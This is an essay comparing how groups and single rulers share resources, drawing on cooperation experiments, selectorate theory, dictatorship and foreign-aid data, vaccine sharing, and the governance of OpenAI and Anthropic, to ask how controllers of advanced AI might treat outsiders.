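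A side earns 70 points more in any single round by competing, but it may earn more over a whole match by cooperating. If the opponent cooperates until somebody exploits it and then competes for good, cooperating throughout earns 1,050 points on average (105 × 10), while competing throughout earns 850 (175 + 75 × 9). If the opponent competes from the start, a player who cooperates once and then competes earns 70 points less than one who competes throughout. Trying cooperation therefore gains 200 points or loses 70, so a player should try it if there is more than about a 26% chance (70 ÷ 270) that the opponent is the cooperative kind.

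The students took a while to act on this. The table shows how often both sides cooperated in the first round of a match. It also includes an earlier experiment in which Kagel and McGee used the same payoffs but told players that each match would last exactly ten rounds.

| Both sides cooperated in the first round | First match | Last match compared |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals, no fixed end | 19.2% | 36.5% |
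| Teams, no fixed end | 10.3% | 55.2% |
| Individuals, ten rounds | 46.2% | 38.5% |
| Teams, ten rounds | 12.0% | 52.0% |

In matches with no fixed end, teams became significantly more cooperative, while the change among individuals could have been due to chance. The difference between these changes was not quite significant in the researchers' most cautious test (p = 0.075), but it was significant when they controlled for match length and the players' experience.

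The results of the ten-round matches are more surprising. Neither side has a selfish reason to cooperate in round ten. If both expect competition in that round, they have no selfish reason to cooperate in round nine either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Perfectly selfish and logical players would therefore never cooperate. Teams learned to cooperate anyway, so being better than individuals at finding the textbook answer cannot fully explain their behavior.

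Cooper and Kagel think psychologists missed this reversal because their experiments usually gave each group only one opponent, so a group that got into a feud couldn't start again with a new one. In their first match, Cooper and Kagel's own teams behaved much as the discontinuity effect predicts. Companies or states racing to build advanced AI may never get the chance to start again with a new opponent.

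Practice may matter less when the incentive to cooperate is very strong. Cooper and Kagel describe a 2019 experiment by Cason and Mui in which teams of three and individuals both cooperated 80 to 90% of the time when each side could see exactly what the other had done. By the calculation above, cooperating was worth trying there even if the chance of facing a cooperative opponent was only 5%.

### What the teams talked about

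Teammates had to write to each other, so Cooper and Kagel could read why they changed their minds. In the first match, more than half of the teams planned to compete every time. Their most common reason was distrust, which 43% of these teams mentioned in the first round, while 19% looked only at the immediate gain. By the fifth to seventh matches, about a third of the teams still planned to compete every time. Of the 32 teams that started with this plan, 20 had a cooperative one by their final match, while only 3 of the other 26 teams switched to competing every time.

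Teams that switched to cooperation without waiting for the other side most often wanted to lead by example. They would cooperate for a round or two, accept the loss, and hope their opponents understood. One student complained that "if we could just send them like one sentence we'd have it made". Other teams were only testing what kind of opponent they had. The teams that led by example generally saw it as an investment, though it can look generous. Some explicitly weighed the points they would lose at first against what they could earn later.

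Teams that were cooperating rarely stopped. Among pairs of opponents who both cooperated in the first round, 1.4% of the teams had left mutual cooperation by the third round, compared with 16% of the individuals. Both teammates had to agree to a change, and when only one wanted it, the team kept its existing policy 87% of the time.

This also kept feuds going. After a round of mutual competition, the chance of a different outcome in the next round was 1.7% for teams and 5% for individuals. At those rates, 86% of team feuds would last at least another nine rounds, compared with 63% of feuds between individuals. A committee that needs everyone's consent might keep a good agreement longer than a single ruler would, but it might also be slower to abandon a pointless conflict.

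In another version of the experiment, one student made all the decisions for a pair while the other watched and could not speak. These students behaved much more like individuals than like teams, which suggests that feeling responsible for a colleague's earnings does not explain why teams learn faster. In the sessions that allow a direct comparison, mutual cooperation in the first round rose from 25% to 56% for students with a silent partner, from 26% to 44% for individuals and from 16% to 68% for teams. The difference between students with a silent partner and individuals was not statistically significant. The advantage of teams seems to have come from talking and deciding together, which a ruler surrounded by silent subordinates would not do.

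### Thinking about the next round

Insko's laboratory also looked for ways to make groups less competitive. *War and Peace* (Cohen and Insko, 2008) reviews three experiments that gave groups a reason to think ahead.

| What changed for the groups | Cooperated without the change | Cooperated with it |
|---|---|---|
| They expected several rounds instead of one | 44% | 72% |
| They took turns instead of choosing at the same time | 45% | 76% |
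| Their opponent copied their last move | 72% | 92% |

In *Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity reduction through the anticipation of future interaction*, Insko, Schopler and colleagues told individuals and groups of three that they would play either once or several times, then stopped everyone after one round. Expecting more rounds reduced the gap in cooperation between individuals and groups from 43 points to 16. Almost all of this change came from groups cooperating more, since individuals cooperated 87% of the time when they expected one round and 88% when they expected more. Nobody had yet had a chance to reward or punish anyone, so the change must have come from what the groups expected.

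The other two come from *Long-term outcome maximization and the reduction of interindividual-intergroup discontinuity* (Insko, Schopler and colleagues, 1998). When groups took turns choosing first, the side choosing second knew what the first had done and always cooperated if the first side had. It could have taken the extra money, but it would have to choose first in the next round and give its opponents the same opportunity. The copying opponents were secretly working for the researchers. Over 15 rounds, the groups that faced them became more concerned with their long-term earnings, and this concern was correlated with cooperation.

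An even simpler method was to have players predict how their choice in one round would affect the opponent's choice in the next. In *Reducing intergroup conflict through the consideration of future consequences*, groups that did this competed less than groups that did not, while individuals rarely competed in either case. A government could easily require its negotiators to do the same.

Expecting further rounds seems to affect individuals less than groups in these experiments, but the individuals already cooperated often and had little room to improve. Van Lange, Klapwijk and Van Munster (2011) make this point in *How the shadow of the future might promote cooperation*, and suspect that Insko's psychology students were unusually kind to begin with. They cite an experiment by the economist Pedro Dal Bó in which individuals cooperated 9% of the time when they expected one round and 46% when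 they expected several.

Their own experiment supports a distinction between kind and calculating cooperation. Each of 100 participants learned that a partner had given them five of ten coins, then decided how many of their own to give in return. Each coin was worth twice as much to the recipient as to the giver. People gave more when they expected ten rounds instead of one, and the increase was larger among those whose earlier choices showed that they mainly looked after themselves. Groups in Insko's experiments responded to the prospect of future interaction much as these self-interested individuals did.

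Expecting more rounds did not lead every group to cooperate. Insko and his colleagues also measured how much groups trusted the other side to cooperate and how inclined their members were to think abstractly. Among groups that expected several rounds, those high in both cooperated 93% of the time. Trusting groups that were less inclined to think abstractly cooperated 74% of the time, and distrustful groups that were more inclined to do so cooperated only 10% of the time. The researchers didn't assign these traits at random, so something else about the groups may explain the differences. Still, a committee that thinks far ahead could be very hostile if it expects only betrayal from the other side.

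### Helping one's own group without hurting another

People may compete in the prisoner's dilemma out of loyalty to their colleagues, hostility to their opponents, or both. *"In-group love" and "out-group hate" as motives for individual participation* (Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv, 2008) introduced a game designed to separate these motives.

The game has two groups, and each member privately decides what to do with some tokens. In a version with groups of three, a token is worth 2 shekels to a member who keeps it. If the member puts it in one pool, everyone in the group gets 1 shekel, including the contributor. The contributor loses 1 shekel, but the group receives 3 instead of 2. A second pool gives the group the same amount but also takes 1 shekel from each of the three people in the other group, so the only added reason to choose it is to make the other group worse off.

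Participants gave almost entirely to the harmless pool and hardly ever to the harmful one. When members could talk with their own group first, they gave more to the harmless pool but not to the harmful one. This suggests that much of the competition in ordinary experiments comes from people wanting to help their own group in a game where doing so hurts someone else. The result also fits the Slovak experiments, in which most people refused to pay to destroy a stranger's money.

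But a committee that kept all its AI wealth for its ingroup would also be choosing the harmless pool, since it would neither take from outsiders nor give to them. A later version of the game is closer to this situation because its second pool gives money to both groups instead of taking it from the other group. Members can help outsiders at no extra cost to themselves or their colleagues. Some still give only to their own group, and people are more willing to withhold help than to do active harm, especially when the groups dislike each other. Sharing AI wealth would usually be harder still, because the ingroup would have to give something up.

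### Does this help outsiders with nothing to offer?

In most of these experiments, groups cooperated when they could expect something in return. Wolf and colleagues found that groups even refrained from pursuing relative gain when it conflicted with their own earnings. Cohen and Insko give an example from the First World War, when soldiers avoided shelling the enemy's supply roads because the enemy could shell theirs in return. This worked without the soldiers liking each other, as long as both sides could still retaliate.

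Outsiders facing a secure AI controller would have no way to use force against it or respond to its choices. In Cooper and Kagel's game, a team that gave up 70 points to lead by example could hope to earn 30 more in every later round, because mutual cooperation paid 105 and mutual competition 75. If the other side can't respond, the team never earns those extra points, and playing more rounds only gives it more chances to give money away. Thinking ahead could even make a controller less generous, because its members might correctly conclude that outsiders' reaction to getting nothing wouldn't affect them.

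The habit of sticking with an existing policy might help outsiders more. Suppose a committee started sharing while it still needed other people's cooperation, and any change required unanimous consent. One generous member could then keep the policy going after the need had passed. I would not put much weight on this, because Cooper and Kagel's teams were sticking with cooperation that still benefited them. If the policy required the committee to give up a great deal every year, its opponents would have a reason to keep raising the subject. The unanimity rule would also protect a policy of sharing nothing.

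Empathy is the main exception to this pattern, because it doesn't depend on getting anything back. Cohen and Insko ran an experiment with 356 people in which groups of three played a single round, so the other side had no chance to respond later. Before choosing, some participants wrote about how members of the other group would feel, and others wrote about the game while trying to stay detached. Those who imagined the other group's feelings cooperated more, though no more than about a quarter of them did. The increase came mostly from people who were not normally very empathetic. Participants could also withdraw for a guaranteed middling payoff, which made cooperating less tempting than in the usual game.

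Cohen and Insko also describe research by Malhotra and Liyanage in Sri Lanka, where Tamil and Sinhalese students attended a four-day peace workshop during the civil war. A year later, they were more likely than students who had not attended to give money to a charity for the other side. They gave to people who could do nothing for them in return, which is what outsiders would need from a secure controller of AI. However, the students who attended may have been friendlier to begin with, and they were giving as individuals, not voting on a committee.

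## Do real governing bodies share more than single rulers?

Governments that depend on many people's support generally treat those people better than dictators who depend on a few, but they don't clearly do more for foreigners. The wealthy democracies gave 0.26% of their income in foreign aid in 2025, while the main Gulf monarchies gave well over 1% of theirs for several decades. Evidence from governments is more realistic than evidence from laboratory experiments because governments control far more money than any laboratory can offer, and they keep it for years. It is also much harder to interpret, because nobody assigns governments to countries at random.

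### How many supporters does a ruler need?

In their 2003 book *The Logic of Political Survival*, Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three other political scientists set out an account of why rulers share, called selectorate theory. It assumes that rulers mainly want to stay in power. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* defines the selectorate as everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the smallest set of people whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and the winning coalition may be close to half of it. A dictator may need only some generals and a few officials.

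A ruler can reward supporters with private goods, such as cash, jobs and monopolies, or with public goods, such as clean water and honest courts, which also benefit everyone else. Suppose a ruler of 20 million people has $1 billion a year and can either give it to supporters or spend it on public services worth $300 to each inhabitant.

| Supporters the ruler needs | Cash for each supporter | Value of public services to each supporter |
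|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10 million | $300 |
| 10 million | $100 | $300 |

The 100 supporters would much rather have the cash, even though the services are worth $6 billion to the country, while the 10 million would rather have the services. The ruler should switch from cash to services at about 3.3 million supporters, because $1 billion divided among that many people is $300 each, which is what the services are worth to each of them. A real ruler would provide some of both, but the share spent on services would still rise with the number of supporters.

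The ruler in this example is equally selfish in both cases. The 10 million inhabitants outside the larger coalition get clean water only because it would be hard to supply their neighbours without supplying them too. People across the border get nothing in either case.

A ruler with a small coalition may not have to give its members the whole budget. In *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*, a talk for the Harvard Growth Lab, Bueno de Mesquita and his co-author Alastair Smith explain that a ruler has to pay supporters just enough that they wouldn't gain by defecting to a rival, and a defector may not get a place in the rival's coalition. If 10,000 people are eligible for 100 places, each has roughly a 1% chance of a $10 million share, which is worth $100,000 on average. In this simplified version, the ruler can buy the loyalty of all 100 supporters for a little over $10 million in total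 and keep nearly $990 million of the $1 billion budget.

The ruler might spend that money on palaces or on hospitals, and the theory is little help in predicting which. This part of the theory is the most relevant to a single person in control of advanced AI, because they might need almost no supporters if AI did the work of soldiers and officials. Nearly everything would then depend on what that person wanted.

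A small committee would be in much the same position as a single ruler. Nine people who answered to nobody could each take $111 million of the $1 billion, and they would be no more tempted by $300 worth of public services than one person would. By this reasoning, the public benefits when a controller has to satisfy many people, and adding a few committee seats makes very little difference.

Leopold II, king of the Belgians from 1865 to 1909, ruled two countries in very different ways. In Belgium he depended on elected politicians, and during his reign the country extended voting rights and restricted child labour. The Congo Free State was his personal possession, and to hold it he needed little more than a private army, the Force Publique, which forced villagers to collect rubber and ivory. Historians disagree about the death toll, but it may have been in the millions.

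The Congo also passed from a single owner to a collective one. After an international campaign against Leopold's abuses, the Belgian state took over the colony in 1908. The worst violence subsided, but forced labour continued, and Belgium governed the Congo largely for its own benefit until 1960. The new rulers answered to Belgian voters, and the Congolese had no vote. Some of the improvement came from foreign pressure rather than parliamentary control.

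### The dispute over the evidence

Countries with large winning coalitions are mostly democracies, so it is hard to tell whether their citizens benefit from the size of the coalition or from something else about democracy, such as a free press. The 2003 book appeared to show that coalition size mattered more.

Clarke and Stone's *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (2008) found a serious mistake in the method of *The Logic of Political Survival*. The book's analysis was supposed to control for democracy, but it controlled only for the part of democracy that coalition size couldn't predict. Coalition size therefore got all the credit for whatever the two had in common, exactly as if democracy had been left out.

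When Clarke and Stone corrected this, 28 of the 70 results they checked were no longer statistically significant, and another 5 were significant in the opposite direction. The book had estimated that people live 13.5 years longer in countries with the largest coalitions than in those with the smallest. Clarke and Stone found that this estimate was more than four times too high, so the difference would be less than three and a half years.

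Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008), in *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, accepted the criticism of their method but not the conclusion. They ran new tests that separated coalition size from the other elements of democracy. Coalition size had a statistically significant effect in the expected direction on 28 of 31 public goods and private benefits. For 25 of them, it explained more than the other elements of democracy did.

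The two sides disagree partly about what it means to control for democracy. Needing many people's votes is a large part of what makes a country democratic, so an analysis that removes the effect of democracy may also remove most of what the theory is about. The original measure of coalition size was also crude, with only five possible values. *A new indicator of coalition size* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022) builds a newer measure from a large database on political regimes and compares it with eight standard indicators of regime type.

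The dispute matters less for AI than it might seem, because on both accounts citizens do better when their government has to answer to a great many of them, and neither account implies that three rulers are better than one.

Another problem, according to Gallagher and Hanson, is that the theory assumes everyone in the selectorate wants the same things. They argue that who belongs to a coalition matters at least as much as its size. Narrow coalitions in China, Vietnam and the capitalist states of East Asia supplied public goods while excluding most people from power. A small group in control of AI could do the same if its members wanted to, so the choice of members matters more than their number.

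### Dictators, juntas and ruling parties

The best comparison between single and collective rulers is among dictatorships, because democracies differ from dictatorships in too many other ways. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) classify autocracies as personalist, military, dominant-party or monarchic in a widely used data set. In a personalist regime, such as Mobutu's Zaire or Saddam Hussein's Iraq, one leader is largely free from control by a party or officer corps. Mexico under the Institutional Revolutionary Party, which changed presidents every six years, was more collective.

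*The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) compared economic growth in 176 countries from 1961 to 2010. Democracies grew by 2.4% a year on average, autocracies with stronger institutions by 2.31% and personalist autocracies by 1.37%. At those rates, an economy in either of the first two groups would more than triple in fifty years, while one in the third would roughly double.

The difference is less certain than these averages suggest. Blattman and colleagues' main analysis allowed for each country's permanent characteristics and its earlier income. They tried seven combinations of measures, and personalist regimes did significantly worse than other autocracies in three. Part of the problem is that researchers disagree about who is a personalist dictator. The correlations between the six measures of personalism ranged from only 0.12 to 0.46, and Mao counts as a personalist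 ruler on some but not others.

Results for public services are more relevant to sharing than results for growth. When Blattman and colleagues measured personalism by how many branches of government could block a decision, personalist regimes had fewer children in school and more child deaths than other autocracies. When they instead measured how far the leader had consolidated power, these differences were not statistically significant, and the clearest difference was lower private investment in personalist regimes. This is some evidence that citizens get better services when other people can block the ruler's decisions, but the result depends on how personalism is measured.

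Blattman and colleagues also define personalist rule as the concentration of power in one person or a small elite. A five-person committee that controlled advanced AI and answered to no one might count as personalist by this definition. The more successful autocracies had ruling parties, legislatures or armies with their own rules and many members, so they are a poor guide to how such a small committee would behave.

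The long-run evidence also somewhat favours parties. *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes* uses data on more than 180 states going back to 1789, and suggests that single-party autocracies grow faster than personalist regimes and monarchies. In *Electoral Authoritarianism and Human Development*, Miller looks at citizens' welfare more directly. He estimates that autocracies that let several parties compete for the legislature do better on infant mortality, literacy and equal schooling for girls, even though the elections are far from fair.

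The infant mortality figures in *Regime Type and Social Performance, 370 Regime Spells 1972-2007* (2018) complicate the answer. A regime spell is an unbroken period under one type of regime.

| Type of regime | Number of spells | Average yearly fall in infant mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Monarchy | 15 | 3.9% |
| Democracy | 120 | 3.0% |
| Limited multiparty | 106 | 2.9% |
| One-party | 40 | 2.3% |
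| Military | 69 | 2.2% |

Over twenty years, infant mortality would fall by about 55% at the monarchies' rate and 37% at the one-party rate. If collective rule were reliably kinder to citizens, we would expect the opposite. But there were only 15 spells of monarchy, and several of the world's monarchies had enough oil to pay for excellent hospitals. Democracies did best on another measure in the same data, making up 2.6% of their remaining shortfall each year, against 2.3% for monarchies. The classification also has no separate category for personalist dictators, so many are presumably counted as one-party or military regimes and may have pulled those averages down.

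Juntas (groups of officers who rule together) are especially hard to generalise about. Geddes, Frantz and Wright (2014) point out that military rulers don't routinely represent the rich. Some redistributed wealth, as in Peru from 1968 to 1980 and Burkina Faso in the 1980s, while others protected the existing order.

### Starting wars

Single rulers look clearly worse than most groups when it comes to starting wars, which is one of the worst things a government can do to outsiders. In *Strongmen and Straw Men*, Jessica Weeks (2012) studied which dictatorships start military conflicts. She found that civilian regimes whose insiders could hold the leader to account were no more belligerent overall than democracies. Personalist regimes were more belligerent because they had no insiders who could restrain or remove a reckless leader, and Weeks argues that the people who rise to lead them also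 tend to be readier to use force.

The group's own views mattered too. Weeks argues that officers are less sceptical of military force than civilians are, so a leader who answers to officers has less reason to avoid using it. Another possible explanation for warlike juntas is that countries facing a territorial threat are more likely both to come under military rule and to fight.

Geddes, Frantz and Wright separate juntas from military strongmen, meaning officers who rule alone. They report, in a review of the research, that strongmen start more international wars than either juntas or civilian dictators. They suggest that strongmen may have more reason to fear exile, prison or assassination if they lose power. This gives some support to Seth Herd's view, described earlier, that insecurity makes rulers dangerous. If fear is the cause, a single ruler whom nobody could overthrow might be less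 warlike than past strongmen. But Weeks's explanation, that personalist regimes select aggressive people, would still apply to anyone who had fought their way to control of AI.

Conflict inside countries follows a less consistent pattern. Using their measure of how far leaders had consolidated power, Blattman and colleagues estimated that riots were about 9 percentage points more likely in a given year under personalist rule than in other autocracies. The average chance of riots across all countries was 25%. Civil war was no more likely under personalist rule by this measure, but it was more likely when they used the measure of who could block decisions.

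These results seem to contradict the laboratory finding that groups are more competitive than individuals. One reason could be that losing a war is disastrous for a ruling party, so its members have a selfish reason to stop a reckless leader. The groups in Wolf and colleagues' study held back for a similar reason. Fear of such a loss did not restrain Belgium, a parliamentary democracy that ran a colony at little risk to most Belgians.

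### Foreign aid from democracies

Wealthy democracies share a great deal among their own people. Their governments typically spend around a fifth of national income on pensions, health care and other social programmes, nearly eighty times what they give to poorer countries.

The standard figures for aid come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies. According to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026), its 34 donor countries gave $174.3 billion in 2025, or 26 cents for every $100 of their national income. The figure for 2024 was 34 cents, according to an OECD press release (2026). Adjusted for inflation and exchange rates, aid fell by 23.1% in 2025, the largest annual drop on record, even though the donors' economies grew by 1.7%.

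The United States cut its aid by 56.9%, which accounted for three-quarters of the drop. Much of this cut followed from one administration's decisions. President Trump froze most foreign aid within days of taking office in January 2025, although Congress had approved the money, and his officials then dismantled the main American aid agency. A system that required more people's consent would probably have changed policy more slowly, much as Cooper and Kagel's teams kept their existing policy unless both members wanted a new one.

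But cabinets and parliaments also made cuts. Twenty-six of the 34 donors reduced their aid. Germany's fell by 17.4%, and the British government announced in February 2025 that it would reduce aid from 0.5% of national income to 0.3% by 2027 to help pay for defence. The OECD projects that aid will fall by another 5.8% in 2026.

Only Norway (1.03%), Luxembourg (0.99%), Sweden (0.85%) and Denmark (0.72%) exceeded the United Nations target of 0.7%. The American figure was about 0.1%. All these governments answer to millions of voters, so having a large coalition can't explain why Norway's percentage was roughly ten times America's. The difference more likely comes from what voters want, or what politicians think they want. This fits the earlier experiments, in which people who were accountable to their ingroup moved towards whatever they thought it approved of.

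Even these figures overstate how much the democracies give away. About 13% of the total, or $23 billion, paid for refugees inside the donor countries. Much of that money goes to landlords and staff at home, although the refugees are outsiders in need. Some of the rest serves the donor's security. Ukraine received $44.9 billion from the donor countries and the European Union's institutions, while the world's least developed countries together received $28.1 billion. Helping Ukraine was arguably generous, but for many European governments it was also a way of defending themselves against Russia. Nearly half of the money for Ukraine, $20.4 billion, came as loans under a scheme led by the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies.

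In *Rich countries slash development aid in a short-sighted move*, the civil-society organisations of the DAC-CSO Reference Group complain that donors have both cut aid and diverted it to other purposes. If so, even the headline figure of 0.26% overstates donors' generosity.

### Aid from the Gulf monarchies

Some of the largest donors in modern history, as a share of national income, have been monarchies. The World Bank calculated that Arab donors, mainly Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, gave an average of 1.5% of their combined national income between 1973 and 2008. That is almost six times the share that the OECD's donors gave in 2025. In the mid-1970s, after oil prices had roughly quadrupled, several Gulf states gave more than 5%. In 2013, the Emirates gave about 1.3%, more than any of the wealthy democracies.

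Much of this aid was also strategic. In the 1970s, much of the money went to Egypt, Syria and Jordan, which were confronting Israel on behalf of the Arab world, and most Arab donors cut Egypt off when it made peace with Israel in 1979. Most Emirati aid in 2013 went to Egypt after its army overthrew a president from the Muslim Brotherhood, a movement the Emirates regarded as a threat. Gulf rulers also had rich, thinly populated countries and much stronger neighbours, so aid may have bought them protection, which a secure AI controller would not need.

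Still, strategy doesn't explain everything. Gulf funds lent cheaply to poor African and Asian countries that had little to offer in return. The Emirates increased their aid by 55.5% in 2025, which the OECD attributes especially to humanitarian aid for the West Bank and Gaza. Sympathy for fellow Arabs and Muslims was probably part of the reason, and it may also explain why people further away got less.

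The source of the money may matter as much as the form of government. Oil revenue resembles the windfalls that players divide in laboratory dictator games more than wage taxes do. A Gulf ruler could give away billions without taxing anyone's wages. Norway, the most generous democracy in 2025, also has a lot of oil and gas, though Sweden and Denmark give generously with little or none. AI wealth might resemble oil wealth if most of it came from machines rather than people's work.

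These monarchies are also not clear cases of one-person rule. Saudi kings traditionally governed with senior princes, Kuwait had an elected parliament for much of the period, and the Emirates are a federation of seven ruling families. They show that small groups with little public accountability can be generous to foreigners for decades, but not whether a lone ruler would have given more or less than these families did.

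Gulf governments share much more cautiously at home. Foreigners make up nearly 90% of the population in Qatar and the Emirates, and very few can become citizens or receive citizens' benefits. Many earn far more than they could in their own countries, but only by working. If AI replaced them, they would lose their main claim to any of the wealth.

### Sharing COVID-19 vaccines

During the COVID-19 pandemic, people everywhere wanted vaccines, but only rich countries could readily buy them. By November 2020, governments had reserved about 7.5 billion doses. Anthony So and Joshua Woo estimated in the *BMJ* that just over half of these were for high-income countries, which have 14% of the world's people. Many of those countries' governments had ordered more than they could use, partly because nobody yet knew which vaccines would work.

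They had also helped set up COVAX, an international programme for buying and sharing vaccines, which aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. It struggled to get supplies because rich governments had already signed contracts with manufacturers, and because India, whose factories it was relying on, stopped most exports during its own outbreak that spring.

In June 2021, the leaders of the G7 promised to share 870 million Covid-19 vaccine doses over the following year, and to deliver at least half by the end of 2021. The World Health Organization thought the world needed about 11 billion. By October, rich countries together had promised 1.8 billion doses and delivered 261 million, or 14%, according to the People's Vaccine Alliance, a coalition of campaigning organisations. COVAX delivered its billionth dose in January 2022, when it should already have delivered 2 billion. By then,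 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose, while many rich countries were giving people their third.

Many doses were also hard to use when they arrived. In November 2021, COVAX and African health authorities complained that most donations came with little notice and little time before they expired. Poor countries turned down more than 100 million doses in December alone, mainly for this reason. Supply became plentiful in 2022, when many people no longer wanted a vaccine. COVAX had delivered nearly 2 billion doses by the time it closed at the end of 2023, which was close to its original target but two years late.

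People died because of the delay. Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated that vaccines would have prevented 45% more deaths in low-income countries if every country had met COVAX's target of vaccinating 20% of its people by the end of 2021.

The governments involved gave away hundreds of millions of vaccine doses, and few governments in history had done anything comparable during an epidemic. But most of the sharing came after they had covered their own populations, including people at low risk. Sharing was also partly in their own interest, because outbreaks abroad could produce new variants and disrupt trade. A nurse in Malawi would have benefited much more from a dose than a healthy young adult in Europe, but she couldn't vote in European elections.

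AI wealth might be easier to share than vaccines were in 2021, because there could be enough for everyone from the start. But rich countries were slow to release even the doses they didn't need, and some expired. A committee of governments might likewise keep much more AI wealth than their citizens could use, in case they needed it later.

The pandemic doesn't offer a good comparison with single rulers. China exported well over a billion vaccine doses, but it sold most of them. Like the Western governments, it used vaccines partly to gain goodwill abroad.

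### What else differs between these governments?

Rich countries can afford better services, and they are also more likely to be democratic. Some of the apparent benefit of democracy could therefore be a benefit of wealth. Researchers can adjust for income, as Blattman and colleagues did, but they can't adjust for everything that makes a country both prosperous and well governed. It is also uncertain which way the cause runs. A war or an economic crisis can let one person seize power, and that person may then look responsible for problems that began earlier.

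The way people become rulers makes it even harder to isolate the effect of sharing power. Personalist dictators have usually outmanoeuvred or killed their rivals, while monarchs may inherit power. If dictators treat people worse, it may be because cruel people win violent struggles for power. In that case, a committee of such people wouldn't help much, and a decent person who came to power peacefully might do well alone.

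In a 2005 paper, the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied the effect of individual leaders by looking at 57 who died in office from illness or accidents, since the timing of these deaths had little to do with the state of the economy. They found that growth often changed noticeably after an autocrat died, for better or worse, especially where few institutions constrained the leader. They found no such effect in democracies. This suggests that the character of a single ruler matters, and that single rule is risky. Blattman and colleagues likewise found that growth varied more among autocracies than among democracies.

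Strategic interest is the hardest motive to rule out when governments give to outsiders. Governments give most readily to allies, neighbours and people who might otherwise cause them trouble. Every government in these comparisons had rivals, and none could be sure that it would never need another country's help. A secure controller of advanced AI might be sure of that. In that position, governments would probably stop giving some of the aid that looks generous, but they might also give some that they now withhold, because they would no longer have to choose between aid and defence.

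## Which groups might control advanced AI, and to whom do they answer?

No company or government is yet secure enough to ignore everyone else, though one might become so if its AI became far more capable than its rivals'. Most of the leading candidates to control advanced AI are formally governed by groups, but a handful of people, and sometimes one person, hold more power than the formal rules suggest. Several candidates have promised to benefit outsiders, but outsiders could do very little to enforce those promises.

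### OpenAI

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit in 2015 and restructured in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation still controls the business, and both have a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* values the Foundation's stake at $130 billion and Microsoft's at $135 billion, or 27%, so the Foundation owned only about 26%. It controls the company through a separate right to choose the directors.

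Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed OpenAI's original restructuring plan, reports that only the Foundation can appoint those directors, though others can also remove them. The Foundation can also halt the release of a model on safety grounds. Its own directors choose their successors, and no shareholder or voter can replace them. The attorneys general of Delaware and California can intervene if the directors neglect the Foundation's charitable purpose. When the restructuring took effect, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, also sat on the board of the company they were supposed to oversee.

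Taken literally, OpenAI's mission includes everyone in the ingroup. But the women in the Southampton experiment competed more when they expected to face particular colleagues. OpenAI's directors regularly face Altman, the staff and the investors, but they will never have to face humanity in that way.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's board had six members and no shareholders to answer to. On 17 November, four of them dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. According to Fortune (2026), nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board reversed its decision. Altman was back within five days. Three of the directors who had dismissed him, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, left the board, although Sutskever had changed his mind and signed the employees' letter. Altman regained his board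 seat in March 2024, after a law firm concluded that the directors had been entitled to dismiss him but that his conduct had not required it.

The directors had the legal authority, but the company would have been worth very little without its staff. In selectorate theory's terms, the employees and Microsoft were the winning coalition. The employees had several reasons to support Altman. Many of them liked working for him, and the board had barely explained why it fired him. They were also about to sell some of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the sale might have collapsed if he had not returned.

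The board gave way to several hundred people who preferred one man, not only to the man himself. It could probably have kept him out if they had been indifferent.

This kind of revolt may become impossible if AI systems do most of the work. Without the threat of mass resignations, a board might find it easier to dismiss a chief executive. But if the chief executive is the one instructing the AI systems, the directors would have no way to enforce their decision.

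Fortune compares OpenAI's old structure to that of Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream company with an independent board that its owner, Unilever, could not easily remove. The board's decision to stop sales in Israeli-occupied territory led seven American states to sell almost $1 billion of pension investments in Unilever. In 2022, Unilever bypassed the board by selling the Israeli business to a local company. Like OpenAI's board, the Ben & Jerry's board could make an unpopular decision without much trouble but could not keep it in force.

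### Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has divided power between two small groups. Its shares began trading in November 2026, and Anthropic (2026) announced that the share sale had closed on 20 November. The company is a public benefit corporation, like OpenAI's business. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

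The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. It has places for five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company. As Zinner explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and appoint new trustees by majority vote.

Shareholders elect the other three directors, but the seven founders control that vote. They jointly own one special share that carries 50.1% of the votes, and a majority of them decides how to use it. Four founders can therefore outvote all other shareholders combined. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that if the founders can't agree, the special share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the ordinary shareholders' votes. If one founder had left and the other six were split three to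 three, for example, the ordinary shareholders would decide.

Founders lose their place in this arrangement if they quit, die or sell too many shares, and can lose it for "cause", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a republished Reuters report. The special share disappears if fewer than three founders remain for 90 days. After that, only about a third of the directors would come up for election each year, so replacing the board would take longer, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

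Investors in Anthropic have much less say than their money would normally buy. After the share sale, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, but neither could vote on general matters. Members of the public received votes, but *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) quotes the company's warning that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome".

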